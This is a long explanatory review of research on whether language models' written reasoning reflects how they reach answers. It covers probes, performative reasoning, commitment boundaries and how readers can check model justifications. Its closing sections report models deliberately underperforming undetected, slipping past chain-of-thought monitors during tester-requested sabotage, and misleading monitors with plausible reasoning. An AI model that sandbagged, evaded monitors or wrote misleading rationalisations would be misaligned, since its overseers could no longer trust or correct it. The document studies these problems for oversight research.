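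The numbers may also be based on very few errors. With a neutral prompt, Qwen3-4B made an unnecessary call only 0.7% of the time with reasoning on, compared with 29.7% with reasoning off. The main experiments tested this model on 177 requests of this kind, which at a rate of 0.7% would produce only one or two errors. The drop in the error rate is better evidence that reasoning matters, since allowing the model to reason prevents nearly all of these calls.

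### Predictable is not the same as settled

A probe measures whether the activations before the reasoning are statistically associated with the answer after it, not whether the answer is already settled. Suppose a model must say whether a shopping bill exceeds £100. A probe might predict "yes" with high accuracy because it detects a long list of expensive items. The model may still need to add up the prices, and a total below £100 would change its answer.

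In Cox and colleagues' results, many of Gemma 2 9B's answers to the sports questions were predictable before the reasoning was written but also depended on it. The probe's AUC was 0.956, yet replacing the reasoning with three dots changed 52% of the correct answers. The dots may have confused the model, since the prompt had led it to expect reasoning. But when the researchers asked for an answer without reasoning, accuracy was still 11 points lower than with it.

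Conversely, the probe for Qwen 2.5 3B had an AUC of only 0.690 on logical deduction, yet removing the reasoning changed none of the 50 answers tested. The model may have computed those answers in the few tokens after the dots, or the simple probe may have missed information present earlier. The researchers tested removal only on correct responses, which were probably the easier ones, while the AUC covers all the test questions. Even so, a poor probe score doesn't show that the answer depends on the reasoning.

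Predictions may also reflect only the topic of a request, not the model's choice. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted which of several tools a request needed from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. They predicted the right tool about as well from the output of a sentence encoder, a separate program that turns the request alone into a list of numbers. A request about rain in Tokyo calls for the weather tool, and any system that represents the request's meaning will contain that information, whether or not it has chosen a tool.

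They used steering to separate topic from choice. Adding the difference between two tools' average activations at the last prompt token made the model call the tool they steered it towards in 56% to 78% of pairs, depending on the model. At the last layer, this could work just by raising the score of the tool's name. In the middle layers, it changed more calls than a direction designed only to raise that score, so it must also have affected an earlier part of the choice. Cox and colleagues could use a similar comparison to measure how much of their effect comes from the answer tokens. But the models in these experiments wrote the tool's name immediately, so the results don't show whether an early choice would stay the same through a long chain of thought.

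Even when a prediction does concern the choice, the probe may rely on information that the network doesn't use to choose. Ke and colleagues found that their probes worked almost as well on randomly selected neurons as on those chosen for their contribution to the network's output. Steering with the neurons that mattered most to the probe had no clearer effect than the controls, but steering with directions built from the neurons that contributed most to the output did change the models' decisions.

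Ke and colleagues ran each request eight times and kept only those where the model made the same decision every time, because all eight runs share the same activations at the end of the prompt and a probe can't give one set of activations two labels. This excluded the requests where the decision was least settled. With reasoning switched off, it removed 22 of Qwen3-4B's 177 test requests. Even a perfect score on the rest wouldn't show how often the model is still undecided when it starts responding.

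A model can also have an early answer and still reason genuinely. In their forum post, Cox and colleagues compare the model to a good mathematics student who knows the answer to an exam question on sight but still derives it, and gives the answer that the derivation supports. A probe would predict this student's answer perfectly. Testing whether the derivation matters would require giving the student a false first impression and seeing whether the derivation corrected it.

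The equivalent test for a reasoning model would be to change the activations only at the last token of the prompt, then let the model write many chains of thought without further interference. If nearly all of them ended in the altered answer, the early state would have determined it. If the model usually returned to its original answer, the reasoning would have contributed to the result. None of these studies ran that test on a reasoning model.

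## Reasoning that continues after the answer has settled

Even when a probe can predict an answer before the reasoning starts, the reasoning can still change that answer. Several researchers have therefore tracked the answer through the whole chain of thought to find the point after which more text doesn't change it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, call reasoning performative if the model is already strongly confident of its final answer but keeps writing without revealing that confidence. The definition concerns only this mismatch between the activations and the text, and doesn't require the model to be putting on a show for a reader.

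### Three readings of a partial chain of thought

Boppana and colleagues studied two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, using questions with four options. Some came from a corrected version of MMLU, where most questions mainly require recall, and the rest came from GPQA-Diamond, a harder 198-question subset of GPQA. The researchers cut each chain of thought at many points and used three methods to try to predict the model's final answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

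One method used probes to predict R1's answers on MMLU. An ordinary probe that reads a single token was right 32% of the time, hardly better than the 28% for a probe trained on random labels. The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which combines all the tokens so far, with a learned weight for each. Its accuracy was 88%, averaged over all positions in the text.

The researchers also used Lanham and colleagues' early answering test, closing the model's thinking section, beginning the answer for it, and recording the probability of each answer letter.

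The text monitor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given the question and the partial reasoning. It was instructed to look for signs that the model favoured an option, without solving the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if it found none.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started much lower and improved at similar rates. One MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave R1's eventual answer a probability of more than 90% before the model had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

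The size of the gap on MMLU depends partly on the monitor's instructions. A well-informed reader could often predict R1's choice immediately by answering the question, but the monitor had to wait for the text to show a preference. The gap therefore measures how late the text disclosed the answer rather than how hard the answer was to guess.

### The performativity rate

To put a number on this gap, Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the accuracy of each method rose. They smoothed the accuracy curves, took the slopes in each 5% of the chain of thought, and averaged the difference:

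performativity rate = | slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy |

Suppose that over a whole chain of thought the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.80 to 0.95 and the monitor's from 0.20 to 0.95. If position runs from 0 to 1, the slopes are 0.15 and 0.75, and the rate is the difference, 0.60. If both accuracies rise steadily from 0.30 to 0.90, the rate is zero. The researchers also calculated the rate using forced answers instead of the probe.

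| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues conclude that reasoning is often performative on easy questions and mostly genuine on hard ones. R1's figures fit this well, but GPT-OSS-120B's rate on GPQA-Diamond was still about half its rate on MMLU. A poor probe might explain part of that. The researchers trained the probes on MMLU and applied them to GPQA-Diamond without retraining, and the one for GPT-OSS-120B averaged only 51% accuracy there. But forced answers, which don't depend on the probe, also gave a rate well above zero.

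The rate can also miss a real gap because it compares slopes, not levels. If the probe stayed 30 percentage points ahead of the monitor throughout, the rate would be zero, even though the text would leave out a good deal. Interpreting R1's 0.012 therefore also requires the accuracy curves, which did start fairly close together on GPQA-Diamond.

### Model size and stopping early

On MMLU, larger models' answers could be predicted earlier in their reasoning. Boppana and colleagues tested four smaller models trained on R1's outputs, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The best probes averaged 55%, 64%, 72% and 73% accuracy across the reasoning, compared with 88% for R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The gap between probe and monitor in the first half of the reasoning was also narrower for the smaller models. The researchers suggest that a larger model stores more of the answers in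 its weights, so it has less to work out in writing.

The models differ in training as well as size, though. The smaller ones learned by imitating R1's text, while R1 learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning. The curves for the three models between 7 and 32 billion parameters were much alike, so most of the contrast comes from the smallest and largest models.

If the later text makes no difference, a developer could save computation by stopping the model early. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached a set threshold and took the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU, a 95% threshold saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold saved 50% and also kept 97%. They report in the abstract savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy, presumably from other thresholds.

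Half the text on GPQA-Diamond was dispensable, even though R1's performativity rate there was almost zero. These results are compatible because the rate measures only whether the text disclosed the answer as fast as the probe could detect it. If a model reaches an answer halfway through, states it immediately, and spends the other half checking it, the text has disclosed the answer on time, but the second half may not affect the answer.

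### The commitment boundary

An average over many answers can't show how a single answer forms. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) examines models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In nearly all of them, the average probability of the final answer rose as the researchers supplied more of the reasoning, and they conclude that the models were using it. This is good evidence that the answers weren't all settled at the start. But the average would also rise smoothly if ten answers each became certain in a single sentence, at ten different points. Each chain of thought could then still end with a long stretch of unused text.

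Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, therefore looked at one chain of thought at a time. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B on two sets of mathematics problems (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, and GPQA-Diamond. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, made the model answer at once, and recorded its confidence, pᵢ, after sentence i. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest jump:

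i* = the sentence i for which pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ is largest

They also set a threshold halfway between the model's confidence with no reasoning and with its full reasoning. They counted the model as having no guess when its confidence was below the threshold. Above it, they recorded a final guess if the forced answer matched the eventual one, and a mid-guess if it didn't.

An invented example is the question of how many positive whole numbers below 100 are divisible by 3 or 5, but not both.

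| Text so far ends with | Forced answer | Confidence | Jump | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no reasoning) | 50 | 0.10 | | No guess |
| 1. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5. | 52 | 0.35 | 0.25 | No guess |
| 2. Together that makes 52. | 52 | 0.58 | 0.23 | Mid-guess |
| 3. But 6 numbers are in both lists, so 52 − 12 = 40. | 40 | 0.95 | 0.37 | Final guess |
| 4. Wait, is 15 × 6 = 90 really below 100? | 40 | 0.96 | 0.01 | Final guess |
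| 5. Yes, so the answer is 40. | 40 | 0.98 | 0.02 | Final guess |

The threshold is 0.54, halfway between 0.10 and 0.98, and the boundary is sentence 3. Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

The measurements suggest that models commit to an answer suddenly. In 3,119 chains of thought from gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the size of the second largest. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the threshold in every chain analysed. The definition alone doesn't show sudden commitment, because any chain in which confidence grows has a largest jump, even if it grows almost evenly.

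The boundary, after which the answer stopped changing, came much earlier in some models than in others. Gemma typically reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the set of questions, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

The text before the boundary often contained real changes of answer. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's chains of thought averaged 688 tokens when they included a mid-guess and 306 when the model went straight to its final answer. The model also tended to pass through the same wrong answers on repeated attempts at a problem, which suggests that these were genuine candidates and not noise from the interruptions.

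These figures leave out the easiest cases. The researchers dropped every chain of thought where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, or where the reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This filter makes the long tails more striking, since they occurred even on questions where the model needed to reason, but it also means the percentages don't describe reasoning in general. Many of the MMLU questions on which R1's reasoning was most performative would have been excluded.

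Scalena and colleagues also discarded chains of thought in which the final answer and a different earlier answer began with the same token, because they measured confidence in an answer from its first token. On AIME 2025, this removed 51 of Gemma's 90 chains, so Gemma's figure for those problems is based on few examples.

### Corrupting the text on either side

Scalena and colleagues also changed a random share of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025, adding or subtracting between 1 and 5. They then forced the model to answer and checked whether its answer matched the original.

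| Numbers changed | Answer survived, changes before the boundary | Answer survived, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The researchers take this as evidence that the text before the boundary produces the answer and the text after it has very little effect. But the two conditions kept different amounts of text. When they altered the earlier part, which included the boundary sentence, they deleted everything after it. When they altered the later part, they left the earlier part intact, so the model could still read the unaltered calculation.

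This difference could account for much of the gap. In the sums that Kang and colleagues altered, changing one copy of a number had little effect while another copy remained, but changing both had a large effect. In the invented example, changing 40 to 43 in sentence 3 and deleting the rest would leave 43 as the latest total in the text, and the model might simply copy it. A fairer test would corrupt the earlier part and keep the later part, which would also show whether the later part can correct the error.

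Changing half of the numbers in the later text altered 28% of the answers, although the earlier text was untouched, so the later text can evidently still affect the answer. Scalena and colleagues say that the late steps have "little to no influence" on the output, which may be true of the steps as the model wrote them.

Stopping the model at the boundary gives similar results. Scalena and colleagues trained attention probes to recognise the model's final guess from its activations, and ended the reasoning once the probes recognised it. On MATH-500, the quickest setting for gpt-oss-20b saved 39% of the reasoning tokens and kept 89% of the full accuracy, while the most cautious setting reported saved 26% and kept 98%. On ZebraLogic, stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens but cut accuracy from 97% to 86%. Some of these losses occur because the probe stops the model before the boundary. They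 show that the boundary is harder to find during generation than afterwards, not that the text after it matters.

### Whether "wait" expresses doubt

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider". Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark these moments, along with sudden realisations, in R1's reasoning on MMLU. In 215 of the 522 chains of thought, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. These chains contained 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096. The researchers conclude that a model is usually uncertain when it backtracks.

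One of their examples supports this well. R1 had to work out what a line of Python 3 code would print. The probe predicted option B, which would have been right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 reviewed the options. At step 38, R1 identified the difference between the versions and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed with it.

The paper's abstract goes further, stating that these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's confidence. That is too strong, because the rate in the confident chains was nearly half the rate in the others. Difficult questions might also lower a model's confidence and separately lead it to write "wait" more often. If backtracking directly reflected a change in the model's leaning, the two should occur close together. In R1's reasoning on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten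 steps after a large shift as at other times, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. With GPT-OSS-120B, backtracking seemed to come before the shift, and the results changed substantially with the window length.

Scalena and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They counted sentences with a word such as "wait", "but" or "check" among their first three words, and found them about equally common before and after the commitment boundary. About 12% of Qwen3-14B's sentences began with "but", whether or not its answer could still change. The researchers regard this language after the boundary as a mere imitation of deliberation.

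The two sets of counts are compatible because Boppana and colleagues compared different chains of thought, while Scalena and colleagues compared the beginning and end of the same ones. A model might write "wait" more often throughout its work on a hard question, including after it has found the answer. *Oops, Wait* (2026) proposes calling the word a "rethink" when it comes before the jump in the answer's probability and explores an alternative, and a "recall" when it comes after the jump and double-checks or restates the result. On this account, a reader can't tell from the word alone which is happening.

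A model can also express real doubt without changing its answer. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) examined three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each. In 84% to 89% of the chains of thought, the model proposed only one answer, but it proposed that answer about 5 to 9 times on average before stopping. A word such as "wait" or "but" immediately followed at least half of the proposals before the last one.

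After each answer the model proposed, Cheng and colleagues inserted a sentence asking it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They built a direction from low to high ratings, as Cox and colleagues had done from "no" to "yes", and steered the models along it. When they raised confidence partway through the reasoning, the models proposed an answer about 4 fewer times and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens. When they lowered it, the models made nearly 5 more proposals and wrote about 2,500 more tokens. Accuracy changed little.

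This suggests that an internal state related to confidence helps determine whether the model checks again or stops. A direction built only from the difference between stopping and continuing had much less effect on the ratings, so the two directions are not the same. The ratings only weakly predicted what the model did next. The correlation between rated confidence and stopping was 0.15, or 0.22 within a single chain of thought, and the highest values possible with these data were a little under 0.6. Some "waits" therefore probably reflect low confidence, but a reader can't assume that any particular one does.

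### Difficulty or model family

Boppana and colleagues attribute performative reasoning mainly to easy questions, while Scalena and colleagues find that the model family matters more than difficulty. The results of *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* seem to support Boppana and colleagues. At each step, the paper estimates from the activations whether the model had committed to the correct answer, and checks whether the text had stated that answer yet. The estimate and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps, averaged over nine models and seven sets of questions. The largest differences were between sets of questions, and the four main models did not differ significantly.

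That test compared overall averages, which can hide large differences on particular questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the activations and the text agreed on 90% of steps for Llama 3.1 8B but only 13% for Gemma 3 27B. On logical deduction puzzles, agreement was lower for Llama (67%) than for Gemma (82%). Such results depend on the combination of model and question set. Question sets also differ in ways other than difficulty, such as whether the answer is a letter, a number or a path through a graph.

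Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each study measured and left out. Scalena and colleagues removed the easy questions, meaning those a model could answer without writing anything, which narrowed the range of difficulty they could observe. The remaining variation was in how long a model keeps writing once it has an answer, and that may well be a habit each model family acquires in training. Boppana and colleagues kept the easy questions, so their results mostly reflect how soon the answer is available. Even so, their two models had rates of 0.012 and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so difficulty doesn't fully explain their results either.

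### An available answer may still change

A correct forced answer shows that the model can give that answer at that point, but not that it will stick with it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) measured the two separately in three successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, using 77 sums with four-digit or six-digit numbers. Dalton gave each stage the reasoning written by all three stages, cut it off after each heading, sentence or arithmetic step, and asked for the total.

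Dalton counts a correct answer as stable only if the answer is also correct at every later point. If the forced answers at seven successive points are right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong, right and right, the correct answer is available at the first point but stable only from the sixth.

Among chains of thought that ended correctly, accuracy followed a U-shape. The model could often give the total before any reasoning, usually could not after the first steps, and recovered near the end. Halfway through the reasoning, only 0% to 18.8% of the answers were stably correct, depending on the length of the numbers and on which stages wrote and read the text. The range was 0% to 44.4% after 80% of the reasoning and 40.0% to 84.4% at the end. These percentages also include chains of thought that led to a wrong total, which partly explains why the last range is so wide.

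Dalton argues that an early probe reading therefore shows only that information about the answer is available, not that the model has settled on it. Forced answers, by contrast, can understate how well the model would do if it continued. A model that has just written "7 + 5 = 12" may give 12 when asked for the total at that point, although it would have gone on to reach the correct total. Dalton also warns that the dip needn't mean the model has lost the answer. Multiple-choice questions should produce fewer errors of this kind, since a partial result is seldom one of the options, so the U-shape doesn't carry over directly to the results for R1.

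A separate experiment by Dalton gives clearer evidence that written reasoning can change an answer the model already has available. On 100 shorter sums, the earliest and latest training stages answered 99% and 98% correctly without any reasoning. Dalton picked out 10 sums that both stages could answer directly but where the earliest stage's own written reasoning had led to a wrong total. After reading that unedited reasoning, the earliest stage repeated the wrong total all 10 times, and the latest stage did so 7 times.

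The commitment boundary comes closer to measuring a settled answer, because Scalena and colleagues checked that confidence stayed high at every later point. But they checked this only in the text the model wrote, not in other continuations it might have written. Testing those means letting the model continue many times from the same point, as Macar and colleagues did with hinted questions. Boppana and colleagues note that this can take too much compute to be practical for very large models with long chains of thought.

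### Redundant text that is not a rationalisation

Text after the answer has settled is a rationalisation only if it was also fitted to the answer. It may be redundant for other reasons, for example because it is a check that confirmed the answer. A shopkeeper who counts the till twice usually gets the same total, but the second count would have mattered if the first had been wrong. Sentence 4 in the invented example is a check of this kind. Real checks sometimes do find a problem. Between 11% and 16% of the chains of thought that Cheng and colleagues studied contained more than one answer, and the models that von Recum and colleagues tested often recovered from planted errors after writing "wait".

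Text can also be redundant because the same information appears elsewhere. Dalton blocked the latest stage of Olmo from using the statement that applied a carried digit while it wrote the rest of its reasoning. This caused little more disruption than blocking a random statement. Also blocking the preceding statement, where the model had worked out the carry, lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 53.6%, while blocking a random pair lowered it to 78.6%. Dalton tentatively suggests that when only the later statement was blocked, the model could recover the carry from the earlier one. But blocking both damaged other digits too, so the loss can't be attributed to the carry alone.

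Boppana and colleagues point out that training mainly rewards reasoning models for correct answers, which favours relevant and accurate text but doesn't discourage writing at length or disclosing the answer late. Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that text written after the answer has settled is useless to the model, because it may have uses their method can't detect, such as adjusting the model's confidence or preparing it for follow-up questions.

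Labels in this literature can imply more than the measurements support. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* classifies 58.0% of the detected mismatches between activations and text as "confabulated steps", meaning mismatched steps where the probability of the correct answer barely changes. The researchers say they use the term only as a description. They also report that the answer never changed during these steps, but this adds little because they selected the steps for their lack of change.

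R1's answer about the "New World Order" comes closer to rationalisation. If the probe was right, the model wrote as though the question were still open after it had settled on an answer, which misleads readers about when it decided. Its stated reasons for choosing B may still have been the real ones. A better test of whether such text defends an answer would be to give the model a wrong answer at the boundary, let it continue, and see whether it corrects the answer or finds reasons for it. Scalena and colleagues came close to this test when they corrupted numbers, but they forced an answer immediately, so the model had no chance to check.

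## What a reader can conclude from a model's justification

Most people who read a model's justification can't edit the reasoning or probe the activations. They must decide whether to act based on the answer and the reasons given. Whether it matters that the reasons came after the answer depends on how the reader uses those reasons.

A reader can treat a model's stated reasons as an argument. An argument is good if its claims are true and support the conclusion, regardless of how it was produced. If a model guesses that a theorem is true and then writes a valid proof, the proof still establishes the theorem.

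A reader can also treat the stated reasons as an account of what led the model to its answer. That account can be false even when the argument is sound, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59. A reader can't confirm the account from the text alone, because a model could write the same words whether or not the stated reasons affected its answer. Confirming it takes other evidence, such as the model's answers to altered questions or its activations.

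### A refused loan

Suppose a bank has a language model assess loan applications. One applicant takes home £3,000 a month, pays £900 a month on existing debts, and would pay £450 a month on the new loan. The model recommends refusal because her repayments would take up 45% of her income and the bank's limit is 40%.

A loan officer can check the argument by confirming the income and debts, looking up the limit and calculating (900 + 450) / 3,000 = 0.45. If the facts and arithmetic are correct and the argument follows from them, the bank's rules support the refusal, even if the model had settled on refusing before it calculated anything.

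The applicant may instead worry that the model would have approved her if she lived in a richer district. To test this, the officer changes only the postcode and runs each version 20 times, since answers vary by chance. If the model refuses 19 times with her own postcode and 6 times with the other, the postcode affects the decision and the explanation leaves it out. The sum is still correct, so checking it would not reveal that the bank is enforcing its limit more strictly in one district than in another.

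If the model refuses 19 times with each postcode, the postcode may still matter. The high repayments may be enough to cause a refusal on their own, hiding an effect the postcode would have in a closer case, as in the OR gate that Heimersheim and Nanda described. The officer should therefore repeat the comparison with existing debts of £600 a month, which brings repayments down to 35% of income.

Lowering the debts also tests the reason the model gave. If the model still refuses and now cites the applicant's short time in her job, it would have refused her even without the 45%, although both factors may have contributed to the original decision.

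The officer can also ask the model for only "approve" or "refuse", without reasoning. If the answer changes, the written reasoning probably contributes to the model's decision. If it stays the same, the explanation may still be accurate, for the reasons that complicate all reliance tests.

Reversing a question works best for comparisons. The officer might ask whether one applicant is a greater risk than another and then, in a new conversation, whether the second is a greater risk than the first. If the model answers yes both times, at least one of its arguments is flawed, and something other than the two applicants' finances is affecting the answers. Consistent answers are less informative, because a model that always marks down one postcode would also pass this test.

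### A second opinion on a painkiller

A doctor asks a model what to give a patient with knee pain and weak kidneys, and mentions that she usually prescribes paracetamol. The model recommends paracetamol over ibuprofen because ibuprofen can reduce blood flow to the kidneys. The doctor checks the patient's kidney tests and the guidance on ibuprofen, and both support the argument.

Unlike a valid proof, this argument can be insufficient even if every line is true. If the patient also has serious liver disease, the usual dose of paracetamol may be unsafe, and a text written to defend paracetamol might not mention that. Checking the claims in the text won't reveal the omission. The doctor could also ask in a new conversation for the best case against paracetamol for this patient, and check those claims too. Evidence that a model wrote its argument to fit an answer is a good reason to look harder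 for omissions, but it doesn't show that the claims are false.

If the doctor wanted a reminder of the relevant facts, she only needs to check them. If she wanted a second opinion, she also needs to know whether the model chose paracetamol because of the kidneys or because she had said she usually prescribes it. To find out, she can ask again without that remark, or say instead that she usually prescribes ibuprofen. If the recommendation changes with her remark, the model's agreement is no evidence that she was right. The argument about the kidneys still counts, because she has checked the facts behind it.

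A convincing argument that nobody has checked is weak evidence if the model could have written one for either answer, as models often did in the reversed comparisons. In terms of odds:

odds after reading = odds before × p(argument | answer right) / p(argument | answer wrong)

Suppose a model's recommendations are right 75% of the time, and it writes a convincing argument for 95% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. A convincing argument then raises the chance that a recommendation is right only to 76%. If the claims in the argument pass a proper check for 90% of the right recommendations and 20% of the wrong ones, passing raises the chance to about 93%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why checking the claims is a better use of a reader's time than judging how persuasive they sound.

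| Check | What it can show about the argument | What it can show about the causes |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the claims | Whether the stated reasons are true and support the answer | Nothing directly |
| Change a suspected factor | Little | Whether that factor affects the answer |
| Ask without reasoning | Nothing | Whether the model needs the text to reach the answer |
| Reverse the question | That at least one of two conflicting arguments is wrong | That the wording affects the answer |

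Researchers often skip the causal checks. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which Zaman and Srivastava were replying to, examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and estimated that 244 of them also treated the chain of thought as a way to make the model interpretable. The share was higher among the medical papers, at 16 of 42. The paper recommends still using written reasoning for communication, but verifying it before accepting it as an account of how the model works, for example by activation patching or by changing the input and seeing whether the answer changes.

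### Reasoning that a model has to write down

A monitor looks for signs that a model is cheating, sabotaging its work or exceeding its instructions, so it usually needs less than a full account of what caused the model's answer. A chain of thought can show these signs even if it leaves out many influences. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, calls the relevant property monitorability. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

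*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why a chain of thought may reveal misbehaviour. Models need to think out loud on hard tasks, and they tend to do so even when they don't have to.

Their argument that hard tasks require written reasoning starts from the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models. As a transformer processes a token, information passes only from lower layers to higher ones. A result computed in a high layer can reach the low layers again only if the model writes it as a token, which the lowest layer then reads. If each step of a calculation needs the previous result and takes one layer, a network with 60 layers can do at most 60 steps internally, and a longer calculation must pass through the text.

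A model's chain of thought wouldn't have to be readable, since the model could in principle give words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues expect that in practice models will mostly use words as people do, because they learned from human writing. They define the externalised reasoning property as follows: on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and people can by default understand it.

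This helps explain why models so often leave hints out of their explanations. A model can choose the option that a professor favours without writing anything about the professor, because doing so takes almost no working memory, whereas planning a cyberattack while avoiding detection probably takes a great deal of it.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for this difference by giving models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that it had done so. Dhoot's results with hints that required a calculation are consistent with this finding. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) accepts that readers can't take everything in a chain of thought at face value, but argues that it may still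 contain enough to monitor models in practice. METR suggests treating the text more as a scratchpad that helps the model remember and plan than as a story about how it reasoned.

OpenAI has found that monitoring a model's chain of thought works far better than monitoring only its actions and final outputs. Models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, perhaps because longer reasoning includes more of the steps that led to the answer.

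The argument from necessity has gaps, most of which Korbak and colleagues point out. It shows only that some of the reasoning must appear in the text. A model could write out the harmless part of a task and do the incriminating part in its activations. Some harmful actions may also take little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important tasks. The propensity to think out loud is even less dependable, because training that rewards short or harmless-looking reasoning could weaken it.

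For a monitor, suspicious text in a chain of thought is therefore much stronger evidence of a problem than the absence of such text is evidence that nothing is wrong. Models that exploit a flaw in a test sometimes write "Let's hack", and a developer who reads that has good reason to step in, even if the sentence doesn't fully explain the model's behaviour.

High scores for the quality of a justification don't rule out post-hoc rationalisation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has a language model rate reasoning for legibility (how easily a reader can follow it) and coverage (how much of the reasoning needed for the answer it includes). These scores can show that a model's reasoning is becoming garbled or skipping steps. But a clear and complete argument would score well on both even if the model wrote it after settling on its answer.

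### A model that can control what it writes

According to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale*, an October 2026 editorial in *Nature Machine Intelligence* argues that no one can assume a model's written steps match the process behind its answer. A reader can examine a plausible explanation as a text, but it doesn't prove what happened inside the system.

The same article describes a thought experiment from researchers at Bar-Ilan University. A person solving a problem at a blackboard loses their memory every ten seconds and can write only one word before each lapse. The words help the person reach the solution, but none records the thinking of the preceding ten seconds. The thought experiment supports METR's view as much as the editorial's, because an observer who read the board would learn a lot about where the work was heading but not why the person chose each word.

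A reader can learn less from a model's reasoning if the model can choose its words to mislead. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its reasoning models had difficulty controlling their chains of thought in this way. That changed with GPT-6 Astra, which the company began to release in September. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, OpenAI gave the model more than 13,000 tasks with instructions about how to write its reasoning. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

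OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage the testers had requested. Financial Express reports that in some of the successful simulated attacks, the model wrote no reasoning and only called tools. In those cases, a monitor that depends on the chain of thought has no reasoning to check.

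OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which people told Astra to evade the monitors. In OpenAI's broader tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also found no sign that Astra was hiding reasoning in unrelated text, so it thinks evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) similarly reports that Astra can't yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems.

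These results fit the argument of Korbak and colleagues rather well, since the written reasoning remains most revealing on the tasks where the model needs it most. But the set of tasks that require written reasoning can shrink. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that runs information through the same layers more than once. In the example with 60 layers, four passes would allow 240 steps before the model had to write anything. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune feared that other companies would take the design further, until models reasoned without any text that a person could read. They did not claim that the design necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor.

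Later evidence doesn't suggest that the decline has stopped. In a summary quoted by the blogger Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report on the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of leading models. They conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

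### When the reasoning misleads the monitor

Reading a model's full reasoning can make a monitor worse at catching violations. Exame reports a test in which the UK institute had GPT-6.2 Astra check logs of simulated tasks where GPT-6 Astra had committed violations. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it was given only the actions and 51% when it was also given the full reasoning.

OpenAI's system card, the safety document that contains the result, doesn't explain the drop or give the number of logs. Perhaps the reasoning included a plausible excuse for each action and the monitor accepted it. The institute also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, so one model may be especially likely to accept an excuse written by another.

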